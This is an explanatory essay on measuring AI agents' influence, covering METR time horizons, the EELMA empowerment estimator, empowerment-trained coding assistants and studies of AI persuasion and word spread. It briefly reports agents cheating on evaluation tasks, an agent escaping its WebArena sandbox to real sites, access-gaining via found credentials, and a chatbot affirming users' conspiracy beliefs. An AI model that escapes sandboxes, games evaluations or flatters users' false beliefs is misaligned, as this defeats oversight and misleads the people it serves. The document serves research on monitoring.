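METR's time horizon is also expressed in hours, so it is easy to mistake for the length of time that an agent's influence lasts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. To find the 50% horizon:

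1. METR estimates how long each of more than a hundred tasks takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled professionals to do them.
2. It runs the agent six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. It finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are. METR says agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may never work for two hours. METR also doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them at the same time.

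How long a task takes can be very different from how long its effects last. Someone could delete the only copy of the gardener's twenty-year planting diary in ten seconds, and the loss would be permanent. A difficult bug might take an expert sixteen hours to fix and leave nothing behind once the researchers delete the sandbox.

The time horizon solves the interface problem, because a strong model completes tasks that a weak model with the same tools can't. It also uses a common unit, hours of human work, instead of steps of unequal length. But it requires tasks with a clear definition of success, so it doesn't measure influence beyond what those tasks require.

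Levine puts the horizon at about sixteen hours as of May 2026, which is about the longest that METR's tasks could reliably measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that month, it warned that measurements above sixteen hours were unreliable with those tasks.

Estimates were already very uncertain below that limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there are few very long tasks and that researchers have often had to guess how long humans would take. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

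METR has since changed the tasks, and in November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The sixteen-hour figure comes from the earlier tasks and should not be treated as METR's latest estimate.

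An agent's measured success rate can depend on the choice of tasks as much as its empowerment depends on the choice of outcomes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its research tasks requiring two to four hours of human work, and 35% of those requiring four to eight. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

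In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He gives four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks at the same success rate. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. METR's human times also come from people new to each project, who usually take longer than those who know it well. But METR itself says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

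## Estimating a language-model agent's empowerment from its transcripts

Song and colleagues wanted a measure that, unlike METR's time horizon, doesn't require a definition of success, because an agent may be good at things nobody thought to test. Their method, EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), estimates effective empowerment from records of what an agent did. They posted it in 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their plain-language summary for the conference compares the method to judging an athlete's versatility instead of a score in one sport. In this section, reach means the influence an agent exercises under its own policy.

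### From text to bits

For an action a taken in state s and a later state s*, effective empowerment is

I(a; s* | s) = average of log₂ [P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s)].

The later state comes after a random delay, which continues after each step with probability γ. The definition comes from an earlier paper on robot assistants, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024).

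In a small maze, an investigator could find these probabilities by counting. The same web page text may never occur twice, so EELMA compares texts by their meaning:

1. Record many runs, and take samples of a current state, an action and a later state from the same run.
2. Convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A small network then compresses it to 32 numbers.
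3. Train a score for how well a later state fits a current state and action. In each batch of 256 samples, the score has to pick out the true later state from those of the other samples.
4. Train a second score in the same way, but without showing it the action.
5. Subtract the second score from the first and average over the samples.

Suppose the gardening agent opens the valve on half of all dry evenings. The bed is wet the next morning 90% of the time if the agent opened the valve and 10% of the time if it didn't, so half of dry evenings lead to a wet bed. Over the whole record, which includes weeks when the water was off, the bed is wet on 30% of mornings. When the agent opens the valve and the bed gets wet, the ideal scores are log₂ (0.9/0.3) = 1.585 and log₂ (0.5/0.3) = 0.737. The 30% cancels when we subtract them, leaving a difference of 0.848 bits. On the one evening in ten when the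 action is followed by the opposite of its usual result, the difference is log₂ (0.1/0.5) = −2.322 bits. The average difference is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits.

The true average can't be negative, even though a single difference can. EELMA's averages are sometimes negative, partly because each score contains an unknown constant. Training doesn't fix this constant, because adding the same amount to the scores of all 256 candidates doesn't change which one scores highest. The constants in the two scores may therefore not cancel. If the first score were 0.6 bits too low throughout, the gardening agent would appear to have −0.07 bits of influence. Contrastive training gives a lower bound on each mutual information, but subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a bound in either direction.

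Overfitting is another source of error. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a related score for simulated robots and found that it overfitted badly when they gave it the starting state.

### Checks in small games

Song and colleagues tested EELMA in two text games where empowerment can also be calculated directly, by counting transitions between states. In one, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid, sometimes pushing boxes. The other was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The Spearman correlation, which compares how the two methods rank the states, was between 0.80 and 0.94. EELMA's typical error for a state was 0.056 bits in the grid and 0.158 bits in the puzzle. The direct values are estimates too, because the transitions were counted from recorded runs.

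The more interesting test used many different sentences to describe the same state. Counting treats each sentence as a new state, so its typical error rose to 0.302 bits in the grid and 0.438 in the puzzle, while EELMA's stayed at 0.048 and 0.127. However, in the paper's appendix, EELMA's mean estimate for the reworded puzzle is only 0.025 bits, against a direct value of 0.295. That gap is too large for a typical error of 0.127 if both were averaged over the same states, so the evidence that EELMA is robust to rewording is good only for the grid.

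Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated empowerment by a factor of 10 to 25 when it was given the definition and transition statistics and asked for the value directly.

### Reasoning, memory and model size

When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason in writing before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. They report drops of 99% and 65%, but the bit values give 95% and 69%. Rounding can't explain either discrepancy, though the effect is large with either set of percentages.

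Showing the agent its last three steps raised its estimated empowerment on the puzzle from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 scored higher, but larger versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 did not. Across these variations, agents with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward.

### Four websites and four models

Song and colleagues ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four sites in WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on sandboxed copies of websites. They compared empowerment with discounted reward, which gives less credit for successes that take more steps. They report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on three sites and no correlation on the fourth, Shopping, where they suspect that reasoning about prices limited performance more than navigation did.

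The high correlations rest on very few points. The paper uses the same symbol for them as for rank correlations, but a rank correlation over four models without ties can only be a multiple of 0.2. Ordinary correlations over the three OpenAI models alone do reproduce the reported range. The same published averages also allow a comparison with plain success rates:

| Site | Correlation with discounted reward | Correlation with success rate |
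|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Reddit | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Shopping Admin | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Shopping | −0.11 | −0.99 |

With three points, even a correlation as strong as 0.94 would occur by chance more than one time in five. The second column is just as unreliable, but it shows how much the result depends on the measure used. o3 succeeded more often than GPT-4o on every site except GitLab, yet its empowerment was lower on all four. On the sites where it succeeded more often, it also took more steps, which lowered its discounted reward.

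In WebArena, the rank correlation across all 16 combinations of model and site is 0.39. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark where agents call tools, it is 0.71 across six combinations. Neither correlation would be significant at the usual 5% level. Empowerment did correlate better than simpler statistics such as the variety of states visited, which had correlations of 0.16 in WebArena and −0.71 in τ-bench. The evidence that empowerment tracks ability on realistic tasks is therefore only suggestive.

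The evidence also comes from old models. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 date from 2024 and o3 from April 2025. None of the three OpenAI models succeeded at more than 18% of the tasks on any site. The tests in the small games included GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No one appears to have independently replicated the results with these models or newer ones. Ji and colleagues study the same quantity, but in simulated robots and game characters.

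### Spotting a log-in

Song and colleagues also wanted to detect when an agent gains more access than intended. They logged the agent out of the shopping administration site, so it had to find a username and password on another page. GPT-4o with one step of memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs, while GPT-4o-mini never did.

Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because there were only 22 invalid entries.

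This result is promising for monitoring because the estimator had no information about what a log-in was. But the researchers picked out the log-in actions themselves before comparing scores. Someone using the method as an alarm would need to know how many harmless actions score as high as entering a valid password. The test is also weaker evidence about agents seeking access on their own initiative, since the standard prompt printed in the paper gives the address of the password page.

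### High scores for failing agents

On the Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly but had about as much empowerment as o3 and GPT-4o-mini. In 43 of 106 runs, it left the sandbox for outside sites, most often the real Reddit. Each site showed it different text, so its actions had many distinguishable results.

That reading is wrong as a measure of ability and only partly right as a measure of reach. The agent did get out of the sandbox, which an investigator would want to know. But these estimates define the state as the page the browser shows, and opening a page usually changes little on the site itself. A click that displays a list of files can therefore get the same score as one that deletes them.

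The τ-bench failure came from error messages. On airline tasks, the three sizes of Qwen2.5 scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits from smallest to largest, the same order as their rewards. On retail tasks the order reversed. All three models passed only 3% to 7% of these tasks, and the smaller ones made up many invalid tool calls. Those calls returned a variety of errors, and the estimator counted that variety as influence.

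Ji and colleagues deal with a similar problem by restricting what counts as an outcome. In Crafter, a survival game like Minecraft, they measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory. Otherwise, an agent could gain empowerment by learning to control its own health precisely, including how to lower it. A customer-service test could likewise count changes to bookings and ignore the wording of error messages.

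### What a predictable agent scores

An agent that opens the valve exactly when the soil is dry scores zero because mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about either variable:

I(a; s* | s) ≤ H(a | s).

The right-hand side is zero whenever the state determines the agent's action, no matter how large the action's effect is. If the gardener's agent always sends the same command when she tells it to open the sluice, the score is zero even though the command floods the valley.

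This matters even when an agent isn't perfectly predictable. If it chooses the better of two commands 99% of the time, its score can't exceed 0.081 bits. Training that makes an agent more reliable can therefore lower its score, and so can always selecting the model's most likely output.

A fall in the score is ambiguous for the same reason. If the score falls when an agent stops reasoning in writing, its actions may have less effect or its choices may have become more predictable. In Song and colleagues' games, rewards tended to move with empowerment, which makes the first explanation more likely there. Without rewards to compare, an investigator couldn't tell which explanation was right.

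### Two bits or a quarter of a bit, for the same agent

Giving a predictable agent different goals makes its actions vary. Suppose the gardening agent always waters whichever of four beds the gardener names, and its record of the state doesn't include her request. The same agent with the same tools scores 2 bits if she names each bed equally often, but only 0.24 bits if she names the first bed 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time.

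Including the request in the state removes even this, because the state then determines the agent's action. This choice arises in practice. In the Tower of Hanoi game, the text the agent saw at each step listed both the goal and the position of the disks.

Evaluators therefore strongly influence the result. Song and colleagues drew goals at random in the games. WebArena had too few tasks to train the estimator, so they added goals written by a language model, but they left those runs out of the average reward. They also cite a theorem that higher empowerment guarantees a higher average reward if goals are spread evenly over all possible rewards and the agent can reach every state. Neither condition is likely to hold on the web.

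Ji and colleagues' approach suggests a way around both limits. They draw a skill, a whole policy that reacts to what the agent sees, at random and measure how much information later states give about which one was drawn. Each skill can be perfectly predictable. For a language-model agent, the equivalent is close to the capacity from the gardener's instructions to the valve, with the instructions drawn at random from a published list. The result would still depend on the list, but readers could see what was on it.

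### How far ahead the discount looks

Song and colleagues state a discount of γ = 0.9 only for their calculation of the maximum possible empowerment in the games. If they used the same discount for the other estimates, the average delay between an action and the later state would have been ten steps. About half of the later states would have come within seven steps of the action, 90% within 22, and fewer than 1% after more than 44.

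Ten steps is a reasonable horizon for WebArena, where successful runs averaged between 14 and 22 steps. It covers only a short time, since at ten seconds per step the average delay would be under two minutes.

Raising γ to 0.999 would increase the average delay to 1,000 steps, but only if the recorded runs lasted that long. Averaging over random delays also hides how quickly influence fades. An investigator could estimate this lag curve by training separate scores for delays of 1, 5 and 20 steps.

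The theorem about average reward holds as the discount factor γ approaches 1, so it offers little support for results at γ = 0.9. The formula in the paper also multiplies each term by γᵗ/(1 − γ), which at γ = 0.9 would make a value that stays constant over time 100 times larger. But the estimator takes a plain average, and the published values fit a plain average.

### An assistant trained to leave the decisions to someone else

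In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used effective empowerment for training instead of measurement. They wanted to train coding assistants, which suggest the next piece of a program as someone types, to increase the user's empowerment. Such assistants often write too much and make the wrong choice where the user wanted to decide.

Their method looks only at the next thing the person types, which corresponds to γ = 0. It then replaces mutual information with its upper limit, the uncertainty about what the person will type. Text that a language model finds easy to predict carries little influence, so the assistant should write it and stop where the text becomes hard to predict:

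1. Take an existing program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how probable each following token is, and multiply the probabilities together.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that continuation.

Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.98 and 0.3. The product of the first three is 0.84, and including the fourth lowers it to 0.25, so the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

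This needs no ratings from users, but it is a crude proxy for influence. A programmer's choice between "total" and "sum" as a variable name may be very hard to predict, even though it doesn't change what the program does.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants on 554 competition problems, with language models playing the programmer. In their best pairing of assistant and simulated programmer, the share of problems solved was 28.2% with their method, 17% with an assistant given no extra training, and 9.7% with an assistant trained to write the next 20 tokens. They claimed an average improvement of 192%, but that figure matches the gain over the 20-token assistant in this pairing alone. Across all six pairings, the average gain over that assistant was about 107%. The 2026 conference abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* leaves out the 192% figure.

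They then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people tried their trained assistant and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen preferred the trained assistant. The reported p-value of 0.015 is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.031. People accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained one's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions.

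The study is decent evidence that programmers like an assistant that stops when it is unsure. It doesn't show that the programmers gained influence, because nobody measured their empowerment with either assistant. A comparison with an assistant that was equally brief for some other reason would help show whether the empowerment objective matters.

### Running or judging an estimate

EELMA is fairly cheap once the runs exist. Training took about four hours on one graphics processor, and estimates settled with about half of the data. Most of the work is in making the result interpretable:

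- **Outcomes.** List the variables that count as the state, and remove the agent's own words from them. The WebArena agents' input included a line repeating their previous action, for example, which would inflate the score if it stayed in.
- **Goals.** Publish the goals and how often each occurs, say whether the state includes them, and give every agent the same mix.
- **Predictability.** Report the entropy of the agent's actions in each state. If it is close to zero, a low score is no evidence of low influence.
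- **Delay.** Give γ, the length of the runs and the duration of a step in seconds.
- **Bias.** Swap actions at random between samples with the same current state and train again. The true value is then zero, so whatever remains is error.
- **Accuracy.** Compare the estimates with direct counts in a small environment with similar text, and repeat the training several times. For GPT-4o-mini on Reddit, three repetitions gave values from 0.37 to 0.47 bits.
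- **Transcripts.** Read the runs with the highest scores, looking for error messages, irrelevant sites and repeated text.
- **Performance.** Report success rates next to the bits, and don't use the score to rank agents that fail almost every task.
- **False alarms.** If the score will trigger a warning, test it on a large sample of ordinary actions as well as on the dangerous ones.

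## Counting influence that passes through human readers and many deployments

Song and colleagues estimate an agent's influence from the text that its tools return during a run. If the gardening agent posts pruning advice on a village forum, their estimate can include the new post on the page, but not the forty neighbours who read it and prune their roses differently. Much of a language model's effect passes through such readers, so measuring it requires counting the people affected as well as the bits of information. Here, "reach" means the influence a model has exercised, including on people who never used it.

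### One switch and a million lamps

Suppose one switch, up half the time, controls a million lamps. The lamps are either all lit or all dark, so together they have 1 bit of entropy, and the switch has 1 bit of influence over them, the same as it would have over a single lamp. If we measure its influence on each lamp separately and add the results, we get a million bits, because the sum counts the same bit once for each lamp.

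Suppose a million people ask a language model whether to dig their gardens in autumn or spring, and all of them follow its advice. If training makes every copy of the model give the same answer, the developer's choice works like the single switch, with 1 bit of influence measured jointly and a million bits summed over readers. If each copy picks an answer at random, both totals are a million bits, but about half the readers dig in each season. The joint total measures how many different patterns of digging the answers could produce, and here it is highest when the answers don't steer readers as a group toward either season.

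Real readers rarely follow advice so closely. Suppose half of them would dig in autumn anyway, and the advice raises this to 52%. If the developer is equally likely to include the advice or leave it out, one reader's decision gives only about 0.0003 bits of information about the developer's choice. The sum over a million readers is about 290 bits. The joint figure is still almost exactly 1 bit, because 20,000 extra autumn diggers are far too many to be chance. If the advice moved readers by 4 points instead of 2, it would change twice as many people, but the sum would quadruple. Neither total is proportional to the number of people changed, so an investigator has to count those people separately.

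### Counting people instead

The following procedure combines ordinary survey methods and is not an established measure:

1. Count the people who read what the model wrote on the subject.
2. Measure how much reading it changes them, compared with a control group.
3. Find the share of the change that remains at a later date.
4. Estimate how many other people each changed person goes on to change.
5. Find out how far the model's copies push readers in the same direction.

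Suppose a million people read the advice about digging, and it convinces 2 in every hundred who would not otherwise have agreed with it. That is 20,000 people. If half of them still agree a year later, 10,000 remain. If each of these persuades 0.1 others on average, they persuade 1,000 people, who persuade another 100, and so on. The total is

10,000 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 11,100 lasting changes.

This assumes that people who hear the advice second-hand pass it on as readily as those who read it, and that the change in them also lasts. The fifth step makes no difference here, because every copy gives the same advice.

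### Users and readers

Companies publish figures that help with the first step. OpenAI said in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users (IT之家, *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, 2026), up from 800 million in October 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that its Gemini app had reached one billion users (Associated Press, *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, 2026). That figure is monthly (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). We can't add the two figures, because they cover different periods and many people use both products.

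These totals also leave some readers out. Other companies build products on Google's models, and Rijo reports that traffic from these products had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. People read some of that text without opening the Gemini app, and some of it goes only to other programs.

For any particular subject, though, the totals are far too high, since most users never ask about it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of getting the voter into the conversation, compared with $100 by traditional campaigning. It concludes that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracy, because campaigns had no easy way to get voters to talk to them. ChatGPT's audience has more than doubled since then, but people who use it for other tasks,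 such as fixing a spreadsheet, have not chosen to discuss politics with it.

### How much one conversation changes a reader

The best evidence for the second step comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation lasting a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. They were randomly assigned to talk with an AI system trying to persuade them, a person trying to persuade them, or, as a control, an AI system chatting about something non-political.

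In the first two experiments, AI moved participants 13.9 points further than the control conversation did. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved them 8.3 points. After practising against the AI, the debaters improved to 9.7, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Someone who asks a quick question and skims the answer would therefore probably be persuaded less than these participants were.

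An average shift of 13.9 points can come from many people each moving a little, so it doesn't mean that 13.9 people in a hundred changed their minds. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people. The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more than the control group.

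Older measurements would give a much lower figure. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that spoken conversations with an AI shifted hypothetical party preferences 65% as much as conversations with a human did. The study designs differ, so the increase since then is only a rough measure of progress, but the 2024 result is no longer a good basis for an estimate.

These experiments probably give an upper range for ordinary use, because the participants were paid to take part and Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade. The 2-point change in the hypothetical case is a guess about advice that people come across while doing something else.

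### How long the change lasts

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the first three experiments for their views again, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 replied. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Participants in the fourth experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and by then neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on giving.

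Assuming that half the change persists for a year therefore looks too generous. If only 14% persists, Hackenburg and colleagues' figure for AI, the hypothetical total falls from 11,100 to about 3,100. The confidence interval alone puts the total anywhere from about 700 to 5,700. But participants usually discussed each policy only once, while people who use a chatbot every day might hear the same view many times. Nobody yet knows whether repetition sustains the effect or adds to it.

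### Words that spread without anyone persuading

The procedure builds a total from its parts, but for vocabulary, researchers can observe something closer to the total. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words much more than people do, most famously "delve". *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) searched 824,634 podcast episodes, the latest from April 2026, for these words. It included only unscripted conversation, to exclude speakers reading out text that ChatGPT had written.

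A synthetic control was used to estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT. It combined other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighted to match the history of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was 44% above the control 13 to 18 months after the release. It was about 30% above in education and business podcasts, though the education result could be chance. There was no rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

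Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below its control, after people began to recognise it as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models began to use it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their controls.

*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in more than 30,000 machine-learning papers and 1,000 conference talks. Words such as "significant" became more common in both abstracts and speech. Talks are weaker evidence than podcasts because speakers often prepare them from written text.

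Yakura and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly in an experiment where 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of them had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. This is strong evidence that a conversation can change someone's word choice for a few minutes, and the podcasts suggest that such changes can add up across a population. It is much weaker evidence that chatbots can change beliefs, because a speaker gives up nothing by saying "mug" instead of "cup".

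### From one person to the next

The podcast figures combine people who picked up "delve" from ChatGPT with people who picked it up from each other, so they don't show how much each person passes on. Yakura and colleagues explored this only in a simulation, where a source connected to many people spread a word far more widely than an equally persistent individual did. The word also reached people who had no contact with the source.

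If each changed person persuades an average of 0.5 others instead of 0.1, the hypothetical total rises from 11,100 to 20,000, and at 0.9 it reaches 100,000. One way to estimate this missing persuasion rate would be to choose at random who talks to the model, then survey their families and colleagues.

Another way to measure influence is to analyze records of who posted what, and when. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2011), in *Information Transfer in Social Media*, calculated transfer entropy between Twitter users from three weeks of 2010 posts that contained web links. For each user and follower, they measured how much the times of the user's posts helped predict the times of the follower's. They divided the past into three periods, of ten minutes, two hours and 24 hours, because people usually respond quickly but sometimes take a day. This left only eight possible histories for each person, which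 limited the amount of data needed. They also subtracted an estimate of the bias that comes from sparse records.

Adding up the transfer entropy from a user to each of their followers gave nearly the same total for Soulja Boy, an American rapper, and Marina Silva, a candidate in Brazil's presidential election. Soulja Boy had six times as many followers, but Silva's posts better predicted what each follower did. A single total therefore can't distinguish weak influence over many people from strong influence over few. Ver Steeg and Galstyan showed the difference by plotting the values for individual followers.

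The method identified real connections only roughly. Transfer entropy had a correlation of 0.22 with the number of links that a follower posted after the user did. The highest values came from promotional accounts that posted identical messages within seconds of each other. Silva and a Brazilian news service also helped predict each other's posts, probably because both were responding to the election. Transfer entropy has the same problem with common causes elsewhere.

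Applying this to a chatbot would require records of its conversations and of what the same people wrote or did afterwards, which few investigators could obtain. Timing would also be less useful than content, since a person might repeat the chatbot's advice weeks later. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Measures of Influence Based on Content Dynamics* (2012), calculates transfer entropy from the content of users' tweets instead of their timing. This would suit a chatbot better, though analysing longer texts would require far more data.

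### Copies that push the same way

A chatbot writes a new answer for each reader, unlike a newspaper, which prints one article for everyone. The chatbot's total influence therefore depends on whether its answers lean in the same direction.

Suppose each conversation raises or lowers its reader's chance of holding some opinion by 2 percentage points, with equal probability. If the conversations are independent, most of these shifts cancel, and the net effect over a million readers is typically about 20 people. If all copies of the agent lean the same way, the net effect is 20,000 people. Even a correlation of 0.01 between conversations gives about 2,000, or 100 times the effect of independent conversations.

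The podcast evidence suggests that copies of ChatGPT did favour the same words. If ChatGPT had favoured different words in each conversation, no word would have risen so clearly in public speech. Yakura and colleagues point out that for about 18 months, millions of people were mostly using one model, GPT-3.5. People now use models from several companies, which could reduce the correlation, but only if those models have different leanings.

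A model's effects can also cancel out when users give it opposing instructions. If two rival campaigns use the same model equally well, it might persuade 20,000 people to support each side. The net change would be zero, although 40,000 people had changed their minds. An investigator should report both the net change and the total number of people who changed their minds.

### Rare effects in very many conversations

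Some effects are so rare that almost no single transcript would contain them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that a conversation could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that did not reflect their own values. They call this "situational disempowerment", which has no direct connection with empowerment in bits. Claude models rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and over 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's.

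A severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude told users they were right that elaborate conspiracies were targeting them. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with this risk.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. At the same scale, that would be 48,000 and 18,000 conversations a day. They think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But the study had no control group, so some of these users might have held the same beliefs without Claude. The figures also count conversations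 in which harm appeared, not the people whom the model changed.

### Who gets the credit

In most of the conversations that risked distorting beliefs, users actively participated by asking for confirmation and building on the answers. In feedback data, users also rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk positively more often than conversations in general. An investigator who attributes the whole outcome to the model overlooks the user's contribution.

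Suppose the gardener's neighbour wants to stop the council draining the village pond, and asks a language model to write a leaflet. Of every 100 people who read it, 12 sign his petition. Only 9 would have signed if he had written the leaflet himself, and 5 would have signed without any leaflet. His decision to send a leaflet produced 7 extra signatures per 100 readers, and using the model produced 3 of those 7. If the developer had trained the model to refuse such requests, the neighbour would have written his own leaflet, so the developer's decision to allow them also accounts for those 3. Each signature also depended on the person who signed, who could have declined.

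These shares add up to more than the number of extra signatures because the signatures depended on all of these decisions together, as the staircase lamp depends on both switches. It is clearest to report one decision and what would have happened if it had been different.

In the experiments with professional fundraisers, AI shifted participants' opinions about 12.8 points more than a neutral chat did, but only 5.9 points more than a conversation with a fundraiser did. A campaign would therefore gain the smaller amount per conversation if AI replaced its human persuaders, and the larger amount if AI talked to people the campaign would otherwise never have contacted. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how often AI persuasion replaces other persuasion.

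### One conversation or every copy

In the hypothetical case, a million conversations produce 11,100 lasting changes, an average of about 0.011 per conversation, or one for every 90. The total and the average describe the same events, and which one to report depends on what counts as the agent, just as the gardener's influence depended on whether the hose timer counted as part of her.

If the agent is one running copy of the model, its reach is about a ninetieth of a person. What that copy writes doesn't affect what the others are writing at the same moment. The figure of 11,100 applies to a decision that changes every copy at once, such as how to train the model or what standing instructions to give it. The developer usually makes those decisions. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that even if all political campaigns had equal access to the best models, the companies supplying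 them could tilt the contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

The unit also affects what a safety check can find. Someone who reads 1,000 random conversations has only about a 53% chance of seeing at least one with a severe risk of distorting beliefs, but the service's operator could expect tens of thousands of such conversations a day.

### Wide influence and aimed influence

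A large count of effects doesn't show that anyone wanted them. The word "delve" spread widely, but Yakura and colleagues describe its spread as incidental. Claude also agreed with users' suspicions in many conversations about conspiracies, but each user brought a different suspicion, so the effects had no common target.

In their experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues chose a position and told the AI to argue for it. The aim of the influence came from these instructions, and different instructions could have made the same model argue the opposite position. To find out whether a model has an aim of its own, an investigator would have to see what it does across many conversations when nobody has given it a position to defend.

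As with the thermostat, we can look at what happens when something blocks the effect. If a system were trying to spread a word, we would expect it to push harder once people began to avoid that word. But when podcast speakers dropped "delve", OpenAI's newer models were also using it less.
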